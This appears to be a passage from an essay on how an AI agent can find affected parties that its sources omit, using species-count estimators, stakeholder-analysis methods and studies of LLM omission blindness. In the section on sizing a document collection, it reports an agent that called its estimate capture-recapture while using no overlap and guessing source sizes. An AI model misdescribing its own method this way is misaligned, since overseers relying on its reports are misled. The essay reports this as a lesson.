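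Silvio Rendón challenged this result in 2019. He estimated Shining Path killings directly in the nine regions with enough overlap and extrapolated to the rest, which gave 18,341 such killings and about 48,000 deaths in all. In a later reply, Rendón reported that the commission's models predicted negative numbers of killings in 26 regions, and he called on the analysts to retract their estimates.

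Two members of the original team replied with new data. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), in *Reality and risk*, acknowledged several limitations in the commission's study but argued that Rendón's method was worse. A government survey published in 2006 had recorded many more killings by the Shining Path. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), a follow-up from the human rights group that worked on the original study, combined the two sets of records:

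| Recorded in the 2003 data | Recorded in the government survey | Shining Path killings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4,340 |
| Yes | No | 6,294 |
| No | Yes | 9,002 |

These figures include an estimated share of the deaths with no known perpetrator. They add up to 19,636 documented killings, more than Rendón's estimate of all killings by the Shining Path, documented or not. The two-list formula gives an estimate of another 13,055 unrecorded killings (6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340). HRDAG distrusts that number because the lists were not independent, and uses it only as a sign of scale.

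Rendón answered that the new count, which he gave as 17,687 without the extra share, fell within his margin of error. Even the figure of 19,636 is within his 95% interval, which ends at 21,045. But if the true number were 21,045, only about 1,400 Shining Path killings would remain unrecorded, which seems unlikely after a single survey had found 9,002 new ones. His criticism of the subtraction method was stronger, and the original team later abandoned the method.

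Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, analysed seven lists that together named 34,962 victims. They recommend an estimate of 58,234 deaths, but a second version of their model gives 65,958. The versions differ in their starting assumption about how likely a death was to be listed. The recommended version mildly favors higher chances, with about as much weight as three or four observations, and this lowers the total by about 7,700. Both versions are flexible models that sort victims into hidden classes. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that such a model can have so many classes that the data no longer determine the total, which makes it hard to say what assumption the estimate depends on.

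New lists can more easily show that an estimate was too low than that it was too high. Rendón's earlier model, in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012), put the total at about 28,000, but the seven lists name more victims than that. No list of names could show that 69,280 is too high, because the remaining deaths might be unrecorded. The disagreement matters less for detecting omission than for writing history, because even Rendón's 48,000 is almost twice the 24,692 deaths documented in 2003.

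### Counting kinds instead of people

An agent usually has documents that mention kinds of people, such as shopkeepers, night-shift workers and wheelchair users, rather than lists of names. It needs to estimate how many kinds it has yet to encounter. Ecologists have the same problem with species. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

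The useful evidence is in the rare kinds. If an agent has read hundreds of mentions and every kind has come up many times, another common kind is unlikely to have escaped it. If many kinds have come up only once, there are probably others that it narrowly missed. Let n be the number of mentions, S the number of kinds seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Two standard estimates are:

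Good-Turing coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Chao1 total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Good-Turing coverage estimates the chance that the next mention will be of a kind already seen, while Chao1 estimates how many kinds there are. Suppose the agent has read 200 mentions covering 20 kinds of affected party, with six kinds seen once and three seen twice. Coverage is 1 − 6/200 = 97%, so the sources can seem nearly exhausted, but the Chao1 total is 20 + 36/6 = 26, which leaves about six kinds unseen. The Chao1 estimate matters more for an agent looking for omitted parties, because a group that sources rarely mention can still suffer the greatest harm.

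The Chao1 formula follows from a model in which a kind that comes up λ times on average has probabilities e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ / 2 of appearing zero, one or two times. When every kind has the same λ, the expected number of unseen kinds is exactly f₁² / (2f₂), using the expected values of f₁ and f₂. When some kinds are rarer than others, the expected number unseen is at least that large. Chao1 therefore estimates a minimum, and it covers only kinds that have some chance of appearing.

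### An agent that sized up a document collection

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Apodex Discovery*, describe an AI agent that attempted this kind of estimate. The agent had to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a set of sources held. It could draw only small samples on a limited budget, and its instructions were to use capture-recapture.

On its first attempt, the agent drew about 30 documents from each source and judged how many were valuable. It then assumed that each source held about 100 documents and scaled up to a total of 108. The correct total was 1,505. The agent had described its method as capture-recapture, but it had not used any overlap. A reader who checked only the sampling and the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the sampling was genuine and the arithmetic was sound.

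A separate AI reviewer, which could not see the correct answer, spotted that the size of each source was a guess. It also pointed out that the agent had already downloaded a digital fingerprint for each document, which would show when the same one came up again. On its second attempt, the agent drew 450 times from one source and got 391 distinct documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. Chao1 then gave:

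391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

The source held 1,498 documents. Good-Turing coverage for the same draws is 1 − 336/450, or 25%, also close to the 26% of the source that the agent had seen. Both estimates worked because the fingerprints identified repeats exactly and, it seems, because every document had a similar chance of being drawn.

The agent correctly estimated how much was unseen in one source, but its total across sources was still wrong. It submitted 2,471, with a range of 2,129 to 2,813, when the correct total was 1,505. The three sources it sampled held 2,412 documents, and it had bought a package of 190 more, so its answer treated about 95% of everything available as both unique and valuable. It had chosen a 3% reduction by hand, after seeing a few copies, to allow for documents that appeared in more than one source. Either that reduction was much too small or the agent counted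 too many low-value documents.

### Can an agent count kinds of affected party?

Kinds of people don't have clear boundaries the way documents do. In the example with 20 kinds, suppose the agent splits "disabled riders", mentioned six times, into six narrower kinds, each mentioned once. It now has 25 kinds, 12 of them seen once, and Chao1 gives 25 + 144/6 = 49 instead of 26. The estimated number of missing kinds has risen from six to 24, although the agent has read nothing new.

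Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* when they estimated how many theorems and diseases language models could name. They asked each model for examples thousands of times, checked the answers against outside databases, and merged names that referred to the same entry. They could do this because an ontology of human diseases exists. There is no comparable catalogue for deciding whether night cleaners and day cleaners are one affected party or two, or whether a group mentioned in a document is affected at all.

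Their results also show the limits of a reassuring estimate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, named 763 diseases, and the estimator predicted that it had no more to name, although the ontology contains 11,872. The estimate was of what the model would name if researchers kept asking, and it may well have been right. Similarly, an agent that asks a language model a hundred times who a bus closure affects, and keeps getting the same 20 answers, has learned only that the model has few more answers to give.

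Retrievers also complicate the estimate because they do not draw documents at random. If twenty similar queries keep returning the same thirty pages, few kinds will appear only once and coverage will seem almost complete, whatever the unretrieved pages contain. Kinds also appear in clusters. Eriksson gives the extreme example of animals that all live in a single cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. A report on disability and transport might introduce ten affected groups at once, and until the agent found that report, its counts would give no sign of them.

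These estimates can still help an agent decide whether to keep looking. If it set its categories beforehand and many of them have appeared only once, it has good reason to continue, provided those groups really are affected. If hardly any have appeared only once, it may have found everyone, or it may have been searching the same few places. Even when Chao1 correctly estimates that six kinds are missing, the agent can't tell from the estimate which ones they are.

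## Building a list of affected parties without relying on the sources

To find out which parties its sources omit, the agent needs an expected list, which is a list of affected parties made independently of those sources. The agent can then check whether each party on the list appears in the sources. Managers, planners and researchers have made such lists for decades and call the practice stakeholder analysis. Each of their methods tends to miss particular people, and an agent that uses one will miss the same people.

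### Starting from those with influence

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman introduced the term "stakeholder" to the study of organizations in 1984. Ajmani and colleagues explain that stakeholder theory defines the term in two ways. The wide definition includes everyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organization's pursuit of its purpose. The narrow definition includes only those whose support the organization needs to exist. A bus company's narrow list might contain the council that funds it, its drivers and its riders, while its wide list would also include the shopkeepers along the route.

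The wide definition still combines people who can affect the decision, such as a developer who wants the bus lane for parking, with people who can only be affected by it, such as a patient who will miss appointments. People who can affect the decision usually make themselves known, so an agent looking for omissions should concentrate on those who can't.

Many methods start instead with the people who can influence a decision. In *Who's in and why?*, Reed, Graves and colleagues (2009) review stakeholder analysis in business, development and natural resource management. They report that businesses mainly used it to "mobilise, neutralise or defeat" stakeholders in pursuit of the firm's aims. A method proposed in 1981 for development projects begins by listing those who could have a role in the decision, then gauges their influence and interest. For the bus route, that list would include councillors,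 the bus company and the drivers' union, but it might leave out the patient.

In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay more attention to a party the more of three attributes they see in it: power to impose its will, legitimacy, and urgency. They call parties with legitimate and urgent claims but no power "dependent", because these parties need someone else's power to get their claims heard. One of their examples is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which local residents and wildlife depended on Alaska's government and the courts.

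The theory describes what managers do, not necessarily what they should do. An agent can therefore use it to predict whom the sources omit. If managers overlook parties without power, their documents probably leave them out too, so the agent should look hardest for parties with a serious stake and no way to press their claims. But the theory only sorts parties that somebody has already thought of, so the agent can't use it to find new ones.

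### Asking people for names

Reed and colleagues warn that organizers often choose stakeholders ad hoc, which can marginalize important groups and bias the results. Snowball sampling is more systematic. The organizer asks each party to name others, then asks those parties the same question.

Suppose the city starts with the bus company, the drivers' union and a residents' association. The first round adds seven names, the second adds four, and the third adds none. The list of 14 looks complete, but it omits the agency cleaners who take the first bus home after a night's work, because nobody on the list knows any of them. A snowball sample can reach only people linked to the starting names through a chain of acquaintances. Everyone else has an inclusion probability of zero, however many rounds the city runs.

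Within the network, well-connected parties are also more likely to be named. If each contact mentions a party 30% of the time, independently of the others, a party with ten contacts has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of being named at least once, while a party with one contact has a 30% chance.

More starting points help if they are far apart. The city could begin separate chains with a clinic receptionist, a night-shift supervisor, a food bank and a language school. If the chains soon reach the same people, the city has some evidence that it is exploring a single network. If they never overlap, there are probably other networks it hasn't found. The same advice applies to an agent that follows links between web pages, since that is a snowball sample of websites.

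### Indirect stakeholders and boundary questions

Value sensitive design, a method for building ethical concerns into technology, asks designers to consider indirect stakeholders, the people a system can affect even though they never interact with it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted publicly reported incidents by who was harmed and found that in most of them, the people harmed had not interacted with the system.

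When a bus route is cut, the indirect stakeholders are all the people who don't ride it but whose lives the cut changes. They include a woman who will have to drive her father to the clinic and every motorist who will meet slightly heavier traffic. Ajmani and colleagues note the criticism that such a broad category may neglect marginalization. The category also comes without a method for identifying who belongs in it.

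The planning theorist Werner Ulrich developed a set of questions that does give some instruction. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, present twelve questions about where a plan draws its boundaries. Three concern its motivation, such as who benefits, three concern control, three concern knowledge, and three concern legitimacy. The planner answers each one twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. Four of the twelve might come out like this for the bus route:

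| Question | As things are | As they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The transport budget | People who need to get around the city |
| Who decides? | The city council | The council, after consulting the neighbouring district |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Analysts of the online survey | Also drivers, clinic receptionists and cash riders |
| Who represents those harmed but not involved? | Nobody | A patients' group and a carers' group |

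Ulrich calls the last row the witness. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* reproduces an earlier wording that also includes the question of who argues the case of those who can't speak for themselves, "including future generations and non-human nature".

A difference between the two columns is a warning of omission, and the city can see it without a census. But the warning depends on who fills in the table, because an official who has never thought about carers will leave them out of both columns. Ulrich and Reynolds therefore want planners to work through the questions with other people, not leave them to experts. They also want people outside a project to use the questions to expose judgments that professionals have imposed on them. They tried the approach in Guyana with Makushi people, who are affected by many land-use projects but not directly involved in them.

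The questions don't settle where the boundary should be. i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) calls that choice a matter of "legitimacy rather than of validity". An agent can use the questions to show the city that its plan has no witness for carers, but the city has to decide whether to find one.

### Tracing who bears each effect

An agent can combine these ideas by starting from the action and tracing its effects outward. The procedure below is untested. An agent could run it before reading any sources, so that they don't shape the list.

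1. Describe the action as a concrete change, such as "From 1 March, no bus runs between the eastern estates and the hospital."
2. Follow each effect through space (where else does it reach?), time (who is there at other hours, or in later years?), money (who pays, saves or earns less?) and dependence (who relies on the person just named?).
3. At every step, ask who bears the effect, and describe them by their situation, such as "someone who finishes work at 5 a.m. and has no car".
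4. Start again from each person or group found.
5. Write down the guess behind each link, so that somebody can check it.

On the bus route, a few of the chains might run as follows.

| Followed through | Effect | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The 5:30 a.m. bus stops running | Cleaners and porters going home from night shifts |
| Time | Those with early clinic appointments can't get there after work | Night-shift workers who are patients |
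| Dependence | A relative has to drive them | Carers, who may never have used the bus |
| Money | The carer gives up hours of paid work | The carer's household |
| Space | Patients without a lift use a clinic across the boundary | The neighbouring district's clinic and its other patients |
| Money | Pupils lose their way to school | The neighbouring district's taxpayers |

A better survey of riders might find the first two groups, since they ride the bus, but even a perfect one could miss the other four, which may not include any riders.

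Describing people by their situation also helps avoid labels that are too broad. "Patients" would look well represented in a set of documents about daytime appointments, even though the documents would underrepresent patients who work nights.

If each party leads to three more, three rounds produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 parties, so the agent has to decide which chains to drop. A cut-off based on group size would remove some of the people it most needs to find. Suppose 200 of the riders work nights, 60 of them attend the clinic regularly, 20 of those would need a lift, and ten have a relative who would give up paid work to drive. An agent that ignored any group smaller than 1% of riders would keep the 200 night workers and drop the ten carers, who may each lose more than anyone else. It would do better to stop following a chain when the harm to each person becomes minor, or when nobody can support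 the next link.

Tracing can miss people from the first step if the description of the closure is incomplete. For example, if it doesn't mention that the bus depot will also shut, the depot's canteen staff will never appear on the list. Tracing is also better at finding practical effects that pass from one person to another, so it may miss people who lose something less tangible, such as a widower whose only conversation each day is on the bus.

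An expected list will also include parties that don't exist. For example, it may include night workers among a clinic's patients when none of them go there. One call to the clinic can correct that mistake, but nobody will call about a group that isn't on the list. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) recommends treating what models generate about policy as hypotheses for experts and the public to check, and an expected list should be treated the same way.

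### The Empty Chair

Language models can already propose missing parties during a live discussion. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested a tool that did this at a student citizens' assembly, where 19 delegates spent three days discussing how their university should meet its climate commitments. The delegates had volunteered instead of being drawn by lot, so they were mostly young people who already cared about sustainability. No staff or faculty took part.

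The trial took one hour. The delegates sat in four groups and spent the first half hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed what they said. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three people whose perspectives were missing, each with a biography, an income and a political leaning. Owners of small local businesses and the university's facilities staff were common examples. The delegates chose one person to explore, and the tool showed what that person might disagree with or find missing. It could also suggest a question that person might ask the panel.

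Delegates rated the tool 6.16 for prompting further discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, apparently out of 7. One called its output "blind spots on demand". At least two groups proposed questions about the cost of sustainability policies for small businesses that closely resembled the tool's questions. Most of the tool's questions did not reach the panel, and delegates found some generic or redundant.

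Delegates also reported more empathy for people with different views on sustainability than they had before the assembly, with the average rising from 5.47 to 6.11. They had spent much of the time in between talking to each other, so Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with the change. The trial had no control group, so we don't know whether a facilitator who just asked "Who isn't here?" would have done as well as the tool.

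The model also had help from its instructions, which said the missing people should not be undergraduates and suggested other members of the university and people living nearby. Facilities staff and local shop owners fit those suggestions closely. The researchers had already worked out roughly where the gap was, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a model would find a gap that nobody had pointed out.

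Some delegates doubted the idea itself. One feared the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting real people. That delegate wanted it to list missing points without inventing characters, but others liked the characters' biographies because they made a concern feel real. Fulay and Roy say they never asked any business owners or university staff whether the invented owners and staff represented them well.

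These doubts matter much less for an expected list, which only has to name the parties and how they might be affected. If an agent writes "small businesses near the campus may face higher costs," somebody can check that claim. If it also writes a speech for a shop owner, it adds opinions that no shop owner expressed, and a reader may think the matter is settled.

### How good are models' lists?

Other tools generate lists without drawing on a discussion. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the top three users, top three affected subjects and top three secondary subjects of several AI systems. For an assistant that decides whether someone needs surgery, it listed surgeons, primary care physicians, radiologists, three kinds of patient, family members, nurses and healthcare administrators. The list is sensible but limited by the quota of three per category.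 It omits insurers and patients whose operations might be delayed if the assistant recommends surgery too often.

The researchers later had a model predict the risks to each stakeholder. For a fraud-detection system, it predicted no risks to one of the nine stakeholders, so the researchers dropped that one from the results as well. An agent that did the same would treat its failure to predict a harm as evidence that there was none.

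In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) deliberately included passive stakeholders, those whom an AI system may substantially affect although they have no part in building or running it. GPT-4 produced many candidates, and the researchers cut them to four for each use. For disease diagnosis, they kept patients, marginalized patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. Half of the final list therefore builds or runs the system, and families and carers have no separate place on it. Four may have been all the experiment could handle, since 251 students had to judge the possible harms, but in this case the main limit on who was included came when people shortened the model's list.

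Neither project measured whether its lists were complete. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) did score models on how well they identified which of 12 broad stakeholder categories each of 644 AI policy records affected. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a list includes most of the right parties (recall) and few wrong ones (precision). Two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, scored no higher than 0.44. A much smaller model the team had trained on earlier policies scored 0.62.

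Two results bear on how an agent should make its list. Giving the large models similar earlier policies to consult narrowed their lists, lowering recall by more than ten percentage points. In a second test with 34 more specific roles, a single prompt covering every role scored 0.05 to 0.14 higher than a separate prompt for each. These were older models, and newer ones may do better.

The benchmark's correct answers may omit affected parties, which is a more serious weakness than the models' age. The answers came from researchers, automatic methods and published expert analyses. If the experts overlooked a group, a model that named it would lose points, and a model trained on such answers would learn to overlook it too. The categories were also fixed in advance, so no model could earn points by finding a party that the benchmark had left out.

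A better test would ask affected people whom a decision touches and compare their answers with a model's. Spangher and colleagues came closest to this when they compared models with people who commented on US federal rules, although they matched arguments instead of lists of parties. Without special instructions, GPT-5 made 37.8% of the commenters' points. When it wrote as seven different kinds of commenter and the researchers pooled the results, the figure rose to 60.4%. Other models also improved, by 12 to 27 percentage points, mostly because they wrote several times as much.

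That is a reason for an agent to draw up its list from several points of view, since checking extra entries takes little effort. But GPT-5 still missed about 40% of the points, and models miss some kinds of points more than others. Experience was the basis for 5.8% of people's arguments and 0.8% of those from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. About three-quarters of labor unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The test also understates what models miss, because people who never heard of the proposed rule didn't comment on it, so their points weren't counted.

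Models have done better on a related task. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025) compared lists by models and human experts of what a piece of software should do. Evaluators rated the models' lists as closer to what was wanted and about 10% more complete, though the difference in completeness was only a trend. A software client can notice what is missing from such a list, but a city official who has forgotten about carers won't notice that they are missing from a list of affected parties.

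### Gaps in the model's own knowledge

A model's list comes largely from its training data, which leaves out some of the same people as the agent's sources. *Synthetic social data* (2025) warns that models are most likely to distort the views of vulnerable groups, such as poor communities and speakers of minority languages, because the data often contains the least about them. A model may still be able to name such groups, which is all a list requires, but the greater danger is that it can name them only in general terms.

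In *Algorithms in the room*, Mills and Sætra discuss a study of how GPT-4 rates the prestige and social value of occupations. Its ratings resembled people's for broad categories such as "doctor", but were less accurate for narrow ones such as "oncologist", which have fewer examples in the training data. A model's list of affected parties could fail in the same way, listing "patients" prominently but omitting "patients who work nights". Tracing effects step by step may help, because the agent can identify the narrower group by reasoning about bus times even if nothing it has read mentions such patients.

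Mills and Sætra also point out that people who need a model's help because they know so little about a group are badly placed to notice the model's mistakes. Someone with different knowledge, such as the clinic receptionist or a night-shift supervisor, should read the model's list and add to it. The agent can't solve the problem by comparing the list with what it finds online, because both come partly from the same web pages and so their agreement means little.

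### Forgotten or unwelcome

All of these methods assume that a party is missing because nobody thought of it, which Mills and Sætra argue is often false. They call some groups "omitted, but not opposed", meaning that decision-makers would consider them if they had the time and attention. For example, a politician from a rich country may back electric cars without thinking of the communities near the mines that supply the minerals. Other groups are "opposed, whether omitted or not". A government that doesn't want to pay compensation to indigenous people already knows they exist, so adding them to a list won't change its position.

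The list could make matters worse. A city that has already decided to cut the route could print the agent's list in an appendix as proof that it considered everyone. Mills and Sætra compare this to what the economist Joseph Stiglitz calls a "façade of inclusiveness", in which developing countries are included in discussions but not heard.

Some evidence suggests that awareness of affected parties isn't enough, because many developers don't consult people they expect their systems to affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of people who build AI systems. Around 30% expected their system to affect people who don't use it, and a similar share expected it to affect the general public. Only 11% had involved affected non-users during development, and 4% had involved the general public.

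The developers may have lacked time, money or permission, so this doesn't show that they were hostile. Mills and Sætra's "opposed" category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes such constraints along with hostility and the wish to avoid conflict. Within that category, a city that can't afford a second survey might be glad to telephone ten carers, but one that wants the route gone will probably refuse.

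Naming a party can also have an effect when officials have to respond. US agencies must answer significant comments on their proposed rules. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Of the comments that the researchers matched to newly added provisions, 26% had their wording adopted directly. This is weaker evidence that naming helps groups that officials oppose or that can't submit comments, but it shows that decision-makers with their own agenda sometimes change a decision when someone raises a point.

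The list can also help people other than the decision-maker. Mills and Sætra suggest that groups without money for experts could use AI to prepare their own evidence, although they caution that people once made similar hopeful claims about the internet. If the city publishes the agent's list, a carers' group could find itself listed and ask why nobody had contacted it.

An agent usually can't tell beforehand whether the city has forgotten a group or would rather not hear from it, but naming the group is one way to find out. If the agent mentions night-shift patients and the city asks the clinic about them, the city had probably overlooked them. If the city tells the agent to delete them from the report, further searching won't help. The agent can still say in its advice that the analysis excludes these patients at the city's request, so that readers don't mistake their absence for a finding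 that the cut won't harm them.

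## Checking the sources against the list

Once an agent has an expected list, it can check whether each party on the list appears in its sources. The list is worth making because experiments suggest that people and language models both do badly when simply asked "Is anyone missing?"

### What people overlook

The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a list of causes, in an experiment they first published in 1978 and described again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They gave college students a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked them to divide every 100 failures among the causes. The full diagram had six named causes, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh category for all other problems. Two groups saw diagrams that lacked three of the six. The researchers warned all the students that the named causes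 probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students with the full diagram attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose diagram lacked those three causes should therefore have put 46.8% under "other". They put only 14.0% there and attributed the rest to the causes their diagram showed. The other short diagram, which lacked the battery, fuel system and engine, produced a similar result.

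| Who saw a short diagram | Share that belonged under "other" | Share they put there |
|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel system and engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram. However, only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

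In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a short diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Officials who read a short list of harms may likewise underestimate the total harm. Adding "and other affected groups" to the list probably won't correct this, since the students had a category for everything else and underused it.

People can also overlook missing information when no category reminds them of it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) ran experiments in which participants formed beliefs from information that reached them selectively. Some corrected fully for the selection, but many stated exactly the belief they would have reached by ignoring everything they hadn't seen. For many of them, the unseen information seems never to have come to mind. An official makes the same mistake by concluding that 58% of riders favor cutting the bus route because 58%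 of survey answers do.

### What language models overlook

Language models have had trouble noticing omissions even when given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71.2 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 30.2 on the poems, but nearly 99.5 when it had to identify inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleted lines.

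Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text affects what a language model writes next. A deleted line is not in the text, so attention has nothing to give weight to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 40.2 to 62.1.

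The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but the markers also showed how many gaps there were and where, which would help any reader. An auditor can't use such markers to find missing affected parties, because placing the markers would require already knowing who was missing.

The scores are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. An agent that can run code could also solve the task with a short program that compares the two texts. Neither improvement would be enough to detect omitted affected parties, because the agent has no complete original to compare its sources with.

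Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested models that had no complete original to compare against. They gave a model the definition of a word and a list of words meant to fit that definition, and asked it to correct the list. Some lists contained two wrong words, some lacked two right ones, and some were already correct.

| Reviewing model | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Words added to each correct list |
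|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to lists that needed none. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the dictionary used as the answer key lacks some synonyms.

To remove that doubt, the researchers gave a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, lists of 15 words and a simple rule such as "contains a double letter". The model only had to scan the 15 words to find an omission. Its detection rate for missing words was 63.6%, but it also added words to 54.4% of the lists that were already correct. That nine-point difference could be due to chance, while the difference for wrong words was 30 points.

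Models did better when they judged one word at a time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 when it had to list all the words that fit a rule and 0.932 when it answered yes or no for each word. With reasoning, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.976 and 0.984. Chen and colleagues think reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each word before it answers.

Reasoning helped less when there was no compact rule to apply. In a harder task, models wrote tests to decide which computer programs were correct. Reasoning reduced the gap between writing tests and judging programs from 0.274 to 0.096 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1. Nobody has a compact rule for whom a bus closure affects, so an agent can't rely on reasoning alone to complete the list.

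Chen and colleagues also give a logical reason why no reviewer can certify that a list is complete just by checking its entries. Suppose an official can always tell whether a named party is affected. Shown a list of riders, drivers and shopkeepers, the official would confirm all three whether or not carers also belonged on it. Only asking about carers would reveal whether they had been left out. A reliable count of affected parties could show that the list was too short, but not who was missing.

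### Omissions in clinical notes

The most detailed test of a remedy comes from medicine. Some doctors use AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a recording of the consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. A common safeguard is to have a second model, called a judge, check the note against the transcript for mistakes.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes to test such judges. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was something added or altered. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give a result of 0.5.

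Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge would have to decide whether to flag a note without a second one for comparison. The version that was best at comparing pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so a flag was little evidence of an omission. Two others, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was accurate and complete, flagged 40 to 42% of notes with an omission but also 32% of complete ones. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and using software to search for a better prompt did not produce a usable judge either.

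The researchers then stopped asking whether anything was missing. Their new procedure had four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades how serious it would be to lose each remaining one.
3. A model checks whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

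This four-step procedure flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told a model to list and check the facts itself, and allowed it to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note, but it returned only a score, while the four-step procedure named the missing fact. An agent looking for affected parties needs to know who is missing so that someone can find them.

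Most of the benefit came from answering a separate question about each fact. On a held-out set of notes, a judge asked the usual open question scored 0.57 at telling faulty notes from complete ones. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised the score to 0.63, while checking each fact separately raised it to 0.79. An agent that pastes its expected list into a prompt and asks whether anyone is missing may therefore get less than half the benefit of checking for each party separately.

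Averaging the answers can hide an omission, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. When the researchers flagged notes with a low average, they caught 7.6% of those with an omission. When they flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

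Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the four-step procedure themselves. The procedure also resembles the way they built the test, which might have given it an advantage. They answer that a cruder fact-by-fact checker with different prompts told the pairs apart about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had reached which verdict, and sided with the procedure every time. This review is only modest support because the physician co-wrote the paper.

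The results also vary by model. When asked an ordinary open question, a judge based on Google's Gemini caught about 20% of the omissions and raised few false alarms, so the open question is of some use with at least one model. Human reviewers may not share the judges' weakness with omissions. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they found only a quarter to a third of each.

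The rates changed on notes from commercial scribes. The four-step procedure flagged 22.4% of notes in which an earlier review had found no error, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the review could have missed omissions. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it caught 32.2% of notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. Auditors who borrow either method should therefore measure its error rates on their own documents.

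### One question for each party

For affected parties, the expected list can do the work of the list of facts. The following adaptation is untested.

1. For each party, write a closed question that includes the effect on it, such as "Does this document describe how the closure would affect people who drive relatives to the clinic?"
2. Ask the question of each document separately, and require the model to copy out the passage and say whose words it contains.
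3. Use a program to confirm that the passage is really in the document, then read it to confirm that it concerns the party and the effect.
4. Record the highest grade the party reaches in any document.
5. Review the parties with low grades one by one instead of calculating an average.

The grades distinguish a party that others discuss from one that speaks for itself.

| Grade | What the sources contain |
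|---|---|
| Absent | No passage about how the action affects the party |
| Mentioned | A passage in which somebody else describes the effect on the party |
| Quoted | Words from a member of the party in somebody else's document |
| Author | A document written by a member of the party or by a group its members run |

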